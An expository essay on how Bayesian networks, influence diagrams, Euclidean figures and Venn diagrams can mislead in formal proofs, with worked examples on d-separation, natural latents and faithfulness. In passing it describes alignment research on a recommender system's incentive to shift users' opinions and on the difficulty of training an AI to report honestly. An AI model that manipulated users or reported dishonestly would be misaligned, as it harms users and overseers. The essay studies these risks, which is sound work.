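# How diagrams mislead in formal arguments about agents and latent variables

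## What the diagrams say: Bayesian networks, influence diagrams and latent variables

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables and arrows, without cycles, that represents an equation about the variables' joint probability distribution. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems do what people intend, use such graphs to state theorems. Some draw causal influence diagrams, which add an agent to the graph, to work out what that agent might gain by observing or influencing something. Others draw Bayesian networks over latent variables, which appear in a model but which nobody observes, to work out when two agents with different models of the world can translate each other's concepts. These diagrams save a lot of algebra, but they are easy to misread, as even the smallest possible one shows.

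The diagram A → B stands for the equation P(A, B) = P(A) P(B | A), which is true of any two variables, including the results of two unrelated coin tosses. The diagram therefore rules nothing out, though a reader may well take the arrow to mean that B depends on A. Removing the arrow would add a claim, because A and B unconnected stand for P(A, B) = P(A) P(B), which is independence. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) warns that "the graph does not assert that the factorization is minimal". A distribution in which all the variables are independent satisfies every graph over them.

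The wording of technical papers sometimes encourages readers to treat an arrow as proof of dependence. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026) says that arrows into random variables "represent probabilistic dependence". The same sentence then gives the exact meaning, which is that the arrows come from the variables on which the distribution is conditioned. Those variables may make no difference to the distribution.

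### Factorisation and d-separation

For any number of variables the equation is

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ),

where the parents of a variable are those with an arrow into it. A distribution satisfies the diagram when this equation holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Markov Condition* derives the formula from the chain rule of probability. List the variables so that every arrow runs from an earlier one to a later one. The chain rule lets anyone write any joint distribution as a product in which each variable appears conditional on everything before it. The diagram then gives permission to strike out, from each term, the earlier variables that are not parents.

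Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, use a burglar alarm as their example. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, which can prompt a call from the security company. The graph has arrows from burglar and earthquake to alarm, and from alarm to call, so the distribution must factorise as P(burglar) P(earthquake) P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) P(call | alarm). If all four variables are yes-or-no, an arbitrary joint distribution takes 15 numbers to specify, while this one takes eight. The reduction comes entirely from three missing arrows, one between burglar and earthquake and one from each of them directly to the call.

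Longer graphs consist of three-variable pieces. In a chain, A → B → C, and in a fork, A ← B → C, information can pass between A and C until the value of B is known. Once the company knows that the alarm rang, hearing about the burglar gives it no further reason to call. In a collider, A → B ← C, A and C are initially independent, but learning the value of B can make them dependent.

Two independent causes can become dependent once their common effect is known. This surprises most people at first, and *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* explains it with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A sprinkler switches on at random, regardless of the weather. Either the sprinkler or rain will wet the grass, so wet grass is a collider between them. Suppose each has probability one half, and the grass is wet exactly when at least one of them occurs. Before anyone looks at the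 grass, knowing whether the sprinkler is on doesn't change the probability of rain. If the grass is wet, the probability of rain is two thirds. It rises to 1 if the sprinkler is also known to be off, and falls to one half if the sprinkler is known to be on.

The graphical test called d-separation extends this to graphs of any size. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which a set Z of variables blocks a path if the path contains either a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. The clause about descendants matters because, in the alarm example, news of the phone call is enough to connect burglar and earthquake. Z d-separates X from Y when it blocks every path between them. In the sprinkler graph, the empty set d-separates sprinkler from rain, but the set containing only wet grass does not.

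When Z d-separates X from Y, the two are independent given Z in every distribution that satisfies the graph. When it does not, the graph guarantees only that they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution. Hitchcock (2010), in *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation*, states that the graph entails an independence if and only if d-separation holds. A particular distribution can still contain independences that its graph does not entail. Excluding these requires a further assumption, faithfulness.

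### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram is such a graph with some nodes marked as belonging to a decision-maker. Influence diagrams were developed in decision analysis to help people choose well, but Everitt and his co-authors use them to predict what a trained system will do. Their causal influence diagram has chance nodes (also called structure nodes) for facts about the world, decision nodes for what the agent chooses, and utility nodes for what it is trying to maximise. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. Influence diagrams need not be causal, so the word "causal" marks an extra assumption that the arrows follow cause and effect in the environment.

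Arrows into a decision node are information links, which show what the agent can see when it chooses. Authors often draw them dotted or dashed to distinguish them from other arrows. Node shapes vary between papers. Decisions are rectangles or squares and chance nodes are usually circles, but utilities are octagons in one paper and diamonds in another.

The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues works through a system that recommends posts to a user. Its designers want the posts to suit the user's interests, but do not want the system to change the user's opinions to get more predictable clicks. The decision node is the choice of posts, and the utility node is clicks. The user's original opinions feed into a model of those opinions, and an information link runs from the model to the decision because the system sees only the model. The posts affect clicks both directly and through another chance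 node, the user's opinions after reading, and the designers are worried about the second route.

The graph doesn't specify how strongly opinions affect clicks, or whether they affect them at all. That requires a model, which adds a function for every node except the decision and a probability distribution over background noise. The decision node gets its function only when the agent picks a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. A model in which opinions have no effect on clicks is compatible with the graph, despite the arrow between them, for the same reason that two unrelated coins satisfy A → B. Tests that use only the graph can therefore show at most that an incentive is possible.

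Recent work uses influence diagrams to prove quite ambitious theorems. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) asks whether developers can train an AI system to report honestly on things they cannot check. In its example, a weather reporter sees three measurements and answers a question. Sunshine influences the measurements, but the developers have no measurement of sunshine itself, so their feedback cannot depend on it directly. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to utility, and this missing dependence is the source of the difficulty. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training.

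Friedl and colleagues call a variable latent at a decision if it is not a parent of that decision node, so latency depends on the observer. Neptune was latent for every astronomer until Johann Galle pointed a telescope at it in 1846. In a diagram, the telescope adds an arrow from Neptune to Galle's decision node. The other line of work uses "latent" for something an agent introduces into its own model to explain what it observes.

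### Diagrams as claims about a given distribution

In the textbook use of a Bayesian network, an author defines a distribution by drawing a graph and filling in the conditional probabilities for each node. Work on natural latents instead starts with a joint distribution and treats a diagram as a claim about it, which may be true or false (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023, *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*). Several diagrams can be true of the same distribution. For example, three independent coin tosses satisfy all 25 directed acyclic graphs on three labelled nodes.

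One of their examples is a widget moving along an assembly line, where an error at one step can cause further errors at the next. The natural diagram is a chain from the widget's state after step 1 to its state after step 4. But the same distribution also satisfies a diagram that starts at step 3, with arrows running backwards to steps 2 and 1 and forwards to step 4. This is an absurd account of manufacturing, but the factorisation is equivalent, and one could even sample from the distribution that way. So an arrow in these diagrams need not point from cause to effect, whereas in a causal influence diagram it must.

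One diagram implies another when every distribution that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The diagram with no arrow between A and B implies A → B, because A → B allows A and B to be independent. The reverse does not hold, since two fair coins glued together so that they always match satisfy A → B but not the diagram without the arrow. Treating such an implication as if it held in both directions is a false converse, which is much harder to spot in larger diagrams.

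Real distributions rarely satisfy an interesting diagram exactly, so the notation needs a measure of error. Wentworth and Lorell use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which for distributions P and Q is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P ‖ Q) is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, it is measured in bits. The order of P and Q matters, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, D(P ‖ Q) is about 0.74 bits and D(Q ‖ P) is about 0.53 bits.

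For a given diagram, let P be the actual distribution and let Q be the product of the conditional probabilities of P that the diagram specifies. An ε written under the diagram means that the error, D(P ‖ Q), is at most ε. If two fair coins A and B agree nine times in ten, the diagram with no arrow between them has an error of about 0.53 bits, which is their mutual information, the amount of information either coin gives about the other. The diagram A → B has zero error, as it does for every pair of variables.

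### Mediation, redundancy and natural latents

The natural-latent work starts from two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observables X₁, …, Xₙ but explain them with different latent variables. *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) defines a latent Λ over X as a conditional distribution P(Λ | X). Both agents use the same distribution of X, and each adds whatever latents it finds useful. The aim is to find conditions under which Alice can be sure, without knowing which latent Bob has chosen, that her latent is a function of his.

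One of the two conditions is mediation. Λ mediates between the observables if they are independent given Λ. The diagram for this is a fork, with Λ at the top and an arrow down to each Xᵢ. The usual example is a die of unknown bias, where the bias is a mediator. Successive rolls are informative about one another, because a run of sixes suggests a loaded die, but they are independent once the bias is known.

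The other condition, redundancy, is that each observable alone carries all the information about the latent that the observables carry together. For two observables, the diagrams are X₁ → X₂ → Λ and X₂ → X₁ → Λ, so once either observable is known, the other adds nothing about Λ. This is the stochastic version; the stricter deterministic version requires each observable to determine Λ, so that Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ) for every i. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate it with a photograph of a bicycle, in which any of several small patches shows the bicycle's colour.

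A simple example shows how the stochastic and deterministic versions differ. Let Λ be the result of a coin toss. Let X₁ consist of Λ and a second toss, and let X₂ consist of Λ and a third, with all tosses independent. Then Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and each of them determines Λ. If we add a fourth independent toss to Λ, the enlarged latent still mediates, and X₁ and X₂ are still equally informative about it, so it passes the stochastic test. It fails the deterministic test because neither X₁ nor X₂ determines the fourth toss.

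The March 2025 and September versions of Wentworth and Lorell's paper have the same title and both use the word "redundant", but their definitions of it differ when there are three or more observables. The March version requires only that any single observable can be dropped without losing information about the latent. The September version requires each observable on its own to determine the latent. For example, let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, let X₃ be 1 exactly when they differ, and let the latent be the pair (X₁, X₂). Any two observables determine this latent but no single one does, so it is redundant under the March definition and not under the September one.

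A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy, exactly or approximately. The standard physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated chunks of the gas give the same temperature reading, and given the temperature (and, in the 2023 account, the pressure), their microscopic states are very nearly independent. The bias of a die is an approximate natural latent between two batches of 1,000 rolls each, because either batch is enough to estimate the bias reasonably precisely. Two single flips of a biased coin have no good natural latent, because although the bias still mediates between them, one flip is far too little data to identify it.

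### The doubled node

Wentworth and Lorell draw "X determines Y" as Y ← X → Y, with Y appearing twice. Read as an ordinary fork, the diagram means that Y is independent of itself once X is known. A variable can be independent of itself only if nothing about it remains uncertain, so X must determine Y.

The error of this diagram is H(Y | X), the conditional entropy of Y given X. The two copies can be treated as variables Y and Y′ that always have the same value, so the true probability of (x, y, y′) is P(x, y) when y = y′ and zero otherwise. The fork instead gives P(x) P(y | x) P(y′ | x). Where the copies agree, the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the fork's is −log P(y | x), and its average is H(Y | X). *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) describes this as the number of bits one needs, on average, to specify Y after learning X.

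In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The first batch's median is a function of that batch, so the doubled-node diagram from the first batch to the median has zero error. The second batch nearly always has the same median, so the doubled-node diagram from the second batch to the first batch's median has an error of about 0.058 bits. Almost all of that error comes from coins whose bias is close to one half.

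An arrow such as A → B allows dependence but doesn't require it, so independent variables satisfy every ordinary graph. Diagrams that repeat a variable are an exception. Y ← X → Y requires Y to depend on X unless Y is a constant, because two copies of one variable are not independent of each other. If Y is a fair coin flip unrelated to X, the diagram has an error of one bit.

### Diagrams, theorems and proofs

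The fork from Λ to X₁ and X₂ is true or false only once someone specifies a distribution. The central theorem in the 2025 paper is also stated with diagrams, but it is a claim about every distribution. It assumes that Λ mediates between the observables and that each observable determines another latent, Λ′. It concludes that Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, meaning that the mediator determines the redundant latent. Intuitively, Λ is the only route by which X₁ and X₂ can share information, so Λ′, which both contain, must have come through Λ. Wentworth and Lorell present the theorem as a figure, with diagrams for the premises and a diagram for the conclusion. The layout and the surrounding words, rather than any arrows in the diagrams, express the "if", the "then" and the claim that the result holds for every distribution.

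The incentive theorems of Everitt and colleagues are about diagrams. They claim, for example, that a graph with a certain path permits a certain incentive, but their proofs consist of ordinary sentences and equations. In the natural-latent work, the proof itself may be a series of diagrams, in which each new diagram follows from earlier ones by a rule for adding arrows, combining graphs or attaching another copy of a variable. A reader can misunderstand one of these diagrams even when it is correct. An author can also apply a rule where its conditions do not hold, or rely on a rule whose algebraic justification contains a mistake. Even if the author makes one of these errors, the theorem may still be true and every diagram in its statement may be correct.

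## When a diagram can serve as a proof

Geometers wrote proofs that relied on figures long before anyone drew a Bayesian network, and they also collected false proofs of this kind. The best known purports to show that every triangle is isosceles (has two equal sides), and nearly every step in it is correct.

### The isosceles fallacy

In any triangle ABC, the bisector of the angle at A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC at a single point O, unless the two lines coincide, in which case the triangle really is isosceles. The perpendiculars from O to the lines AB and AC meet those lines at R and Q. The argument then has three steps.

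1. Triangles ARO and AQO have the same angles and share the side AO, so AR = AQ and OR = OQ.
2. O lies on the perpendicular bisector of BC, so OB = OC. The right-angled triangles ORB and OQC therefore have equal hypotenuses and one other pair of equal sides, which gives RB = QC.
3. Adding these lengths, AB = AR + RB = AQ + QC = AC.

The first two steps are sound. The third also requires R to lie between A and B, and Q between A and C, which the text doesn't establish. The reader assumes it because the usual figure shows O inside the triangle.

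Coordinates show the mistake. If A is (0, 0), B is (8, 0) and C is (0, 6), the two lines meet at O = (7, 7). Then R is (7, 0), between A and B, but Q is (0, 7), beyond C. The correct lengths are therefore AB = 7 + 1 = 8 and AC = 7 − 1 = 6. Bogomolny's *All Triangles Are Isosceles* explains why O is never inside the triangle. Both lines bisect the same arc of the circle through A, B and C, so they always meet on that circle.

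The error is in the order of the points along the lines AB and AC. Moving O outside the triangle is not enough to correct it. If someone draws O below BC with both R and Q beyond the ends of their sides, then AB = AR − RB = AQ − QC = AC, and the false conclusion still follows. When AB and AC are unequal, one of the two points always falls on its side and the other beyond it. Careful drawing usually shows the right order, but sometimes the difference is too small to see. If AB is 8 centimetres and AC is 7.9, Q is only half a millimetre past C, about the width of a pencil line.

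### What Euclid takes from a figure

Euclid's proofs rely on figures, yet mathematicians used them for two thousand years with very little disagreement about which steps were legitimate. The philosopher Ken Manders proposed an explanation in *The Euclidean Diagram* (written in 1995, published in 2008), which distinguishes between exact and co-exact properties of a figure. Exact properties, such as the equality of two lengths, disappear if the figure changes even slightly. Co-exact properties, such as one angle containing another or a point lying between two others, survive some range of small changes. According to Manders, Euclid lets the reader take only co-exact properties from the figure and always justifies exact ones in the text.

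Proposition 16 of Book I, for example, states that if side BC of a triangle ABC is extended to D, the exterior angle ACD is larger than the angle at A. Euclid bisects AC at E, extends BE to F so that EF = BE, and joins F to C. Triangles ABE and CFE are congruent, so angle BAE equals angle ECF. All of this is in the text. The figure contributes only the fact that angle ACD contains angle ACF and is therefore larger. A slightly crooked drawing would still show this containment, though the lengths and angles that should be equal would not be.

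The isosceles fallacy, however, depends on the order of A, C and Q, which is a co-exact property, so restricting readers to co-exact properties doesn't block it. Manders adds that the figure has to follow the construction, so nobody may sketch O wherever it looks natural.

Even a correctly drawn diagram shows only one case. For example, a perpendicular from a corner of a triangle to the line containing the opposite side always falls inside the triangle if all three angles are acute, but can fall outside if one is obtuse. Someone who generalises from a drawing of an acute triangle will wrongly conclude that the perpendicular falls inside every triangle.

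*A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2008) gives an even simpler case. Let a and b be points on a line L, and let c and d be on opposite sides of L. Draw the line M through c and d, and let e be the point where M crosses L. In the obvious drawing, e is between c and d, and it is also between a and b. The first fact holds in every such figure, but the second doesn't, since a and b could both be on the same side of e. The cross looks the same after a quarter turn, so the reader can't tell from the picture alone which fact holds in every such figure, and has to know how the picture was constructed.

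### A formal system for Euclid

Formal systems for Euclid handle this in different ways. Nathaniel Miller's system requires the prover to draw every arrangement that a construction could produce and check that the conclusion holds in all of them. *CDEG User's Manual* (Miller, 2011) describes a computer program based on it. The number of cases can become very large, and Euclid's text has no such exhaustive lists. John Mumma's earlier system, Eu, uses a single figure, with rules about which of its features the prover may use.

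Avigad and colleagues' system E uses no figure. Its "diagram" is the collection of co-exact facts that the construction guarantees, together with their direct consequences. These facts use a short list of relations, such as "b is between a and c" or "a and b are on the same side of L". Exact claims about lengths, angles and areas have their own rules, and other rules connect the two kinds of claim.

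In the example of the two crossing lines, c and d are on opposite sides of L by construction. One rule then implies that L and M cross, so the prover can introduce the crossing point e. Another rule places the crossing point between any two points of M that are not on the same side of L, so e is between c and d. No rule implies that e is between a and b, because the construction does not fix where a and b are relative to M.

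E has the four things logicians ask of a formal system. Its syntax defines which expressions and steps are allowed. Its semantics defines which expressions are true, based on ruler-and-compass constructions in the ordinary plane. It is sound, meaning that everything its rules can derive is true under the semantics, and complete, meaning that the rules can derive every truth of the form that E's theorems take. Soundness is enough to rule out the isosceles proof. That proof adds AQ and QC to get AC, which requires "Q is between A and C". This is false in the triangle with sides 6, 8 and 10, so no sequence of steps in E can derive it for triangles in general.

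Writing Euclid's proofs in E also reveals gaps in them. In Proposition 2 of Book I, Euclid carries out a construction without showing that a certain point lies inside a circle, and E requires a short argument that it does. E also requires an explicit statement that points are distinct where Euclid assumes it without saying so.

One could object that a system without pictures shows only that Euclid's proofs never needed them. Leibniz thought so, and wrote that the force of a demonstration does not depend on the figure. Avigad and colleagues reply that a proof is diagrammatic because it treats certain inferences as immediate, even if it includes no drawing. That definition is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether a drawing can itself be a line of a proof.

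### Shin's Venn diagrams

The logician Sun-Joo Shin used Venn diagrams to show when a diagram can serve as a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams* (2001) traces the history from Leonhard Euler, who in the 18th century drew one circle inside another for "all A are B" and two separate circles for "no A is B". John Venn changed the convention in 1881. His circles overlap in every possible combination, so an overlap alone doesn't indicate whether the sets share any members. Shading a region means that it is empty. Charles Peirce later added a mark for regions with something in them. Shin's first system, Venn-I, uses shading for an empty region and an x for a region that has at least one member. A line joining several x's means that at least one of their regions has a member.

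Venn-I has six rules, roughly as follows.

- Erase a circle, the shading of a region or a whole chain of x's.
- Erase one x from a chain if it stands in a shaded region.
- Lengthen a chain by adding an x in another region.
- Add a new circle that overlaps every existing region.
- Combine two diagrams into one that has the information of both.
- If a whole chain of x's stands in shading, which is a contradiction, draw any diagram at all.

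Suppose no cats are dogs and some pets are cats. Shading the overlap between cats and dogs represents the first premise, and an x in the overlap between pets and cats represents the second. In the combined diagram, the dog circle divides the region of pet cats in two, so the single x becomes a chain of two, one inside the dog circle and one outside. The x inside the dog circle is in a shaded region, so the second rule removes it. Erasing the cat circle then leaves an x among the pets that are not dogs, which proves that some pets are not dogs.

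The second rule needs its condition. Lengthening a chain weakens a statement from "this region has a member" to "this region or that one has a member". If we could erase any x, the system would also allow the reverse step, which is invalid. Erasing a circle also requires care. When we erase the cat circle, we must also erase the shading inside it. The part of the dog circle that the shading covered no longer has a boundary, so a reader might conclude that there are no dogs.

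Shin proved Venn-I sound and complete in a dissertation, *Valid Reasoning and Visual Representation*, which argues that "the correct application of these rules will not lead to fallacies". This directly answers the suspicion that pictures are inherently unreliable in proofs. Someone can still apply the rules incorrectly, for example by forgetting to split the x when adding the dog circle, and the result does not establish whether the premises are true.

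Completeness covers only what a system's diagrams can express. Venn-I has no diagram for "either all A are B or no A is B". Shin's second system, Venn-II, adds lines between whole diagrams to express such alternatives, and is also sound and complete. It can express exactly as much as monadic first-order logic, which can describe the properties of single things but not relations between them. It therefore can't express the difference between "every lock has some key that opens it" and "one key opens every lock". This is a serious limitation for diagrams about agents, because many of the theorems concern what happens for every policy or for some model.

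The d-separation test is sound and complete in a similar sense, for the independences that a graph guarantees.

### Free rides

Drawing the premises of an argument sometimes draws the conclusion too. Jon Barwise and Atsushi Shimojima called this a free ride. For example, "all whales are mammals" and "all mammals are animals" can be drawn as Euler circles, with the whale circle inside the mammal circle and the mammal circle inside the animal circle. This also puts the whale circle inside the animal circle, without a separate step. In a proof written in sentences, "all whales are animals" would be a third line, justified by a rule.

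The free ride is safe because containment on paper follows the same law as containment among sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Shimojima's more general hypothesis that drawings have their own constraints, and that their usefulness depends largely on how well those constraints match those of the subject.

A free ride does not mean that a diagram contains extra information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001, revised 2025) relates free rides to a distinction by Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon. Informational equivalence means that anything one representation conveys, the other conveys too. Computational equivalence is stricter, because people must also be able to draw the same inferences from both with equal ease and speed. The three whale sentences and the three circles are informationally equivalent but not computationally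 equivalent.

Bayesian networks also offer free rides. In the chain for the assembly line, a reader can see that information from step 1 has to pass through step 2 to reach step 4, and so can tell without algebra that steps 1 and 4 are independent given step 2. This independence follows from the local assumptions.

### Over-specific drawings

The same constraints cause trouble when the subject does not share them. In an Euler diagram of the earlier premises about cats and dogs, the cat and dog circles are separate, and the pet circle has to overlap the cat circle. The premises don't determine where the pet circle goes in relation to the dog circle, so the person drawing has to choose. If the pet and dog circles are separate, the diagram shows that no pets are dogs. If the pet circle surrounds the dog circle, the diagram shows that all dogs are pets, which is false because some dogs are strays.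 Only a partial overlap fits the facts, but the premises don't imply it.

Euler solved this by drawing all three figures and accepting only what they have in common, which is that some pets are not dogs. This resembles Miller's method for geometry. Venn blamed the notation, because Euler's circles show how classes are actually related and cannot represent our "imperfect knowledge" of those relations.

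Sometimes even drawing every case isn't enough. For example, four people might each belong to three of four clubs, with each person missing a different club. Any three clubs then have a member in common, but no one belongs to all four. Circles can't represent this correctly if their overlaps stand for shared members. By Helly's theorem, if every three of four convex regions in the plane have a point in common, then all four do. A drawing that includes every three-way overlap will therefore also include a four-way overlap, which wrongly implies that someone belongs to all four clubs.

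The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a version of this example, which it credits to Oliver Lemon and Ian Pratt, but lists only three of the four triples as premises. Those three do not force the false overlap. One can draw A, B and D in a ring so that each pair overlaps around an empty gap, then draw a large circle C around them all. The fourth premise, that A, B and D have a member in common, rules out this arrangement. The slip is small but illustrates the subject well, since the accompanying figure has a fourfold overlap in the middle, which makes the missing premise easy to overlook.

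Keith Stenning and Jon Oberlander argued in 1995 that limited abstraction is characteristic of graphical systems. A sentence such as "some pets are cats" can leave everything about dogs undecided. A graphical system requires its user to specify certain kinds of information in every drawing, and can leave them open only with the help of extra conventions. Stenning and Oberlander also thought that this specificity is what makes pictures easy to reason with, since there are fewer possibilities to keep in mind. Venn's shading and Peirce's marks show the cost of relaxing it. They let a single diagram represent partial knowledge, but readers have more conventions to learn and can see less at a glance. (Experiments on how people actually read set diagrams come later.)

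Bayesian networks require a direction for every arrow, even when the distribution doesn't favor one. The distribution of the two glued coins is symmetrical, but the author still has to draw an arrow from one coin to the other, and a reader may see meaning in that choice.

### String diagrams

In a string diagram, wires stand for variables, and boxes stand for processes that take inputs and produce random outputs. The diagram is read from bottom to top, so a box with no wires below it is a source, such as a coin toss. One symbol copies a value, and another discards it. These diagrams represent processes in a Markov category, which is roughly a collection of processes that can be run in sequence or side by side, with copying and discarding. Discarding the output of a box has the same effect as discarding its input and never running it, because the probabilities of the outputs add up to 1.

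Some rules for changing a string diagram only allow its parts to be moved. If two boxes, f and g, sit on separate wires, sliding one above the other does not change the diagram's meaning. Neither box uses the other's output, so running f and then g is the same as running g and then f. The laws of the category guarantee this for every choice of f and g, so bending or sliding the wires preserves the meaning as long as the connections stay the same. Because these rules express equations, they work in both directions and cannot introduce a false converse, whereas most of the natural-latent rules for combining Bayesian networks work in only one direction.

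Some moves that look equally valid are wrong. Suppose that a box tosses a fair coin and a copier duplicates the result, giving two coins that always match. Sliding the copier down through the box would leave two boxes and two independent tosses. Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025) note in *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality* that this copying equation holds exactly when the box is deterministic. Wentworth and Lorell express the same idea with a doubled node.

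Conditioning on evidence is harder to fit into this framework because it requires dividing by the probability of the evidence. Jacobs and colleagues draw a shaded box around the part of a diagram that needs this normalisation, and give rules for moving the box and eventually removing it. In one example, two components fail with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3, and an alarm condition holds if at least one has failed. The probability that the second component has failed is (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2 if the condition holds, and zero if it does not. The graphical method produces a new box containing both probabilities, which can be connected to the rest of the network.

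The removal rule requires a source with full support, meaning that every output has positive probability. If the source has inputs, this must hold for every input. In the simplest case, the shaded box compares an observed value with the source's output and returns the observed value. Normalising then gives back whatever was observed, so one can replace the whole box with a bare wire. But if the source is a coin that always lands heads and the observation is tails, there is nothing to normalise, and the replacement is wrong. A deterministic box with more than one possible output value never has full support, which limits the rule's use because authors in this field often want one variable to determine another.

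### Bayesian networks as proofs

*Bayesian Networks and Proof-Nets* (Di Guardia, Ehrhard and colleagues, 2026) uses linear logic, which tracks each time a proof copies or discards an assumption, to treat a Bayesian network as a proof. A proof-net is a graph that represents a proof in this logic. The paper adds boxes that hold conditional probability tables to proof-nets, and shows that the resulting graphs correspond to Bayesian networks. The syntax includes a test for which graphs count as proofs. When each wire carries a single variable, a graph passes exactly when its flow of information contains no cycles, which is also a requirement for Bayesian networks.

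Their proof that a version of d-separation is sound is mostly a matter of cutting a graph in two. To test whether X and Y are independent given Z, first prune the boxes whose outputs play no part in the question, then remove the wires that carry Z. If no path now joins X to Y, the graph splits into two parts whose only shared variables are in Z. The joint distribution is then a product,

P(x, y, z) = f(x, z) g(y, z).

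Write F(z) for the sum of f over x, and G(z) for the sum of g over y. Then P(x, z) = f(x, z) G(z), P(y, z) = F(z) g(y, z) and P(z) = F(z) G(z). Wherever P(z) is positive,

P(x | z) P(y | z) = f(x, z) g(y, z) / [F(z) G(z)] = P(x, y | z),

which is the independence.

The sprinkler example shows why the pruning comes first. If the question concerns only rain and the sprinkler, the box for wet grass is irrelevant and gets pruned, leaving the two causes unconnected. If the question is about rain and the sprinkler given wet grass, the box stays. Removing its output wire leaves it attached to both causes, so they remain connected and the test does not guarantee independence. The graphical operation therefore handles colliders correctly without a special rule. Di Guardia and colleagues prove only that a missing path implies independence, so a remaining path does not establish dependence.

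### A checklist for a diagram logic

Anyone who wants to use diagrams as steps in a proof has to settle the following points.

1. Which drawings are well formed? This includes whether cycles are allowed and whether a variable may appear twice.
2. What makes a diagram true? The answer has to cover missing marks as well as visible ones, since in a Bayesian network the missing arrows make the claims.
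3. Which features of a finished drawing may a reader use? The rest, such as the side of a line on which a point happens to fall, are accidents.
4. What has to accompany the picture in words? Euclid's figures need the construction beside them, and a theorem about agents needs its quantifiers and assumptions.
5. Which changes to a diagram are allowed, under what conditions, and in which direction?
6. Has someone proved each rule sound, and for which class of cases? A proof for exact diagrams may not cover approximate ones, and a proof that assumes full support doesn't cover distributions with zeros.
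7. Are the rules complete, and for which statements? If they are not, a failure to derive a diagram is no evidence that it is false.

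## Arrows and latent nodes that need not correspond to anything

A Bayesian network constrains a distribution only through its missing arrows. If we add an arrow from A to C in the chain A → B → C, no arrows are missing, so every distribution over the three variables satisfies the graph.

The same asymmetry applies to paths. A path is open if the conditioning set does not block it. If no path between two variables is open, they are independent given the conditioning set, but an open path does not imply that they are dependent. The mistaken inference is tempting partly because d-separation is known to be "complete", which sounds as though the test should work in both directions.

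### What completeness guarantees

If a conditioning set does not d-separate two variables, completeness guarantees only that some distribution with that graph makes them dependent given that set. That distribution may not be the one under study. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl 2013, first presented in 1989) explains why no better test is possible from the graph alone. An independence that d-separation misses can't hold in every distribution with that graph, so finding it requires looking at the probabilities.

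This leaves open whether a single distribution can make every connected pair dependent at once. In *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, Meek (2013, first published in 1995) distinguishes two versions of completeness. Atomic completeness allows a different distribution for each connected pair and conditioning set, while strong completeness requires one distribution that works for all of them. Others had already proved the strong version for Gaussian distributions, and Meek proved it for discrete ones. Strong completeness rules out inferring from a graph alone that at least one of several connected pairs is independent. For example, the graph A → B → C does not imply that either A and B or B and C are independent, because some distribution makes both pairs dependent.

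Completeness results for incentives in influence diagrams follow the same existential pattern.

### Two ways to violate faithfulness

Under faithfulness, the assumption that a distribution has no independences beyond those its graph entails, an open path between two variables implies that they are dependent. However, the diagram does not show whether faithfulness is assumed.

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, and let Y = X₁ xor X₂, which is 1 when the coins differ. The natural graph is X₁ → Y ← X₂. If X₁ is 0, Y equals X₂, and if X₁ is 1, Y is the opposite of X₂, so in both cases Y is 1 with probability one half. Y is therefore independent of X₁ despite the arrow between them, and by symmetry it is also independent of X₂.

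The arrow from X₁ to Y is still necessary. Without it, the graph would require Y to be independent of X₁ given X₂, but once X₂ is known, X₁ determines Y. Two variables can thus be independent even when the graph would be wrong without an arrow between them.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how fragile such an independence is, but it biases the wrong coin. It says that X₁ and Y become dependent if X₁ is 0 with probability 51%. The argument above never used the fairness of X₁, so X₁ and Y stay independent, and X₂ and Y become dependent instead. To make X₁ and Y dependent, we have to bias X₂. If X₂ is 0 with probability 51%, then Y is 1 with probability 0.49 when X₁ is 0 and 0.51 when X₁ is 1. A small change to one parameter still destroys an independence, as the paper claims, but the resulting dependence is tiny. If X₁ is fair, its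 mutual information with Y is about 0.0003 bits.

Cancelling effects are another way to violate faithfulness. Suppose that X affects Y both directly and through M:

M = 2X + N₁

Y = 3M − 6X + N₂

Here N₁ and N₂ are independent noise. The effect of X on Y through M is 2 × 3 = 6, and the direct effect is −6. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 3N₁ + N₂, which doesn't contain X. X and Y are therefore independent although two open paths join them, and even an experiment that randomized X would find no effect on Y. If the experimenter also held M fixed, each extra unit of X would lower Y by 6.

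*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) gives an everyday example. Opening a window lets in cold air but also prompts the thermostat to turn up the heating. If the two effects offset each other exactly, opening the window does not change the room's temperature.

### Are violations too rare to matter?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that such coincidences almost never happen. Meek made this precise for discrete variables by showing that if we fix a graph and the number of values each variable can take, then draw the entries of all the conditional probability tables from any smooth distribution, the probability of an unfaithful distribution is zero.

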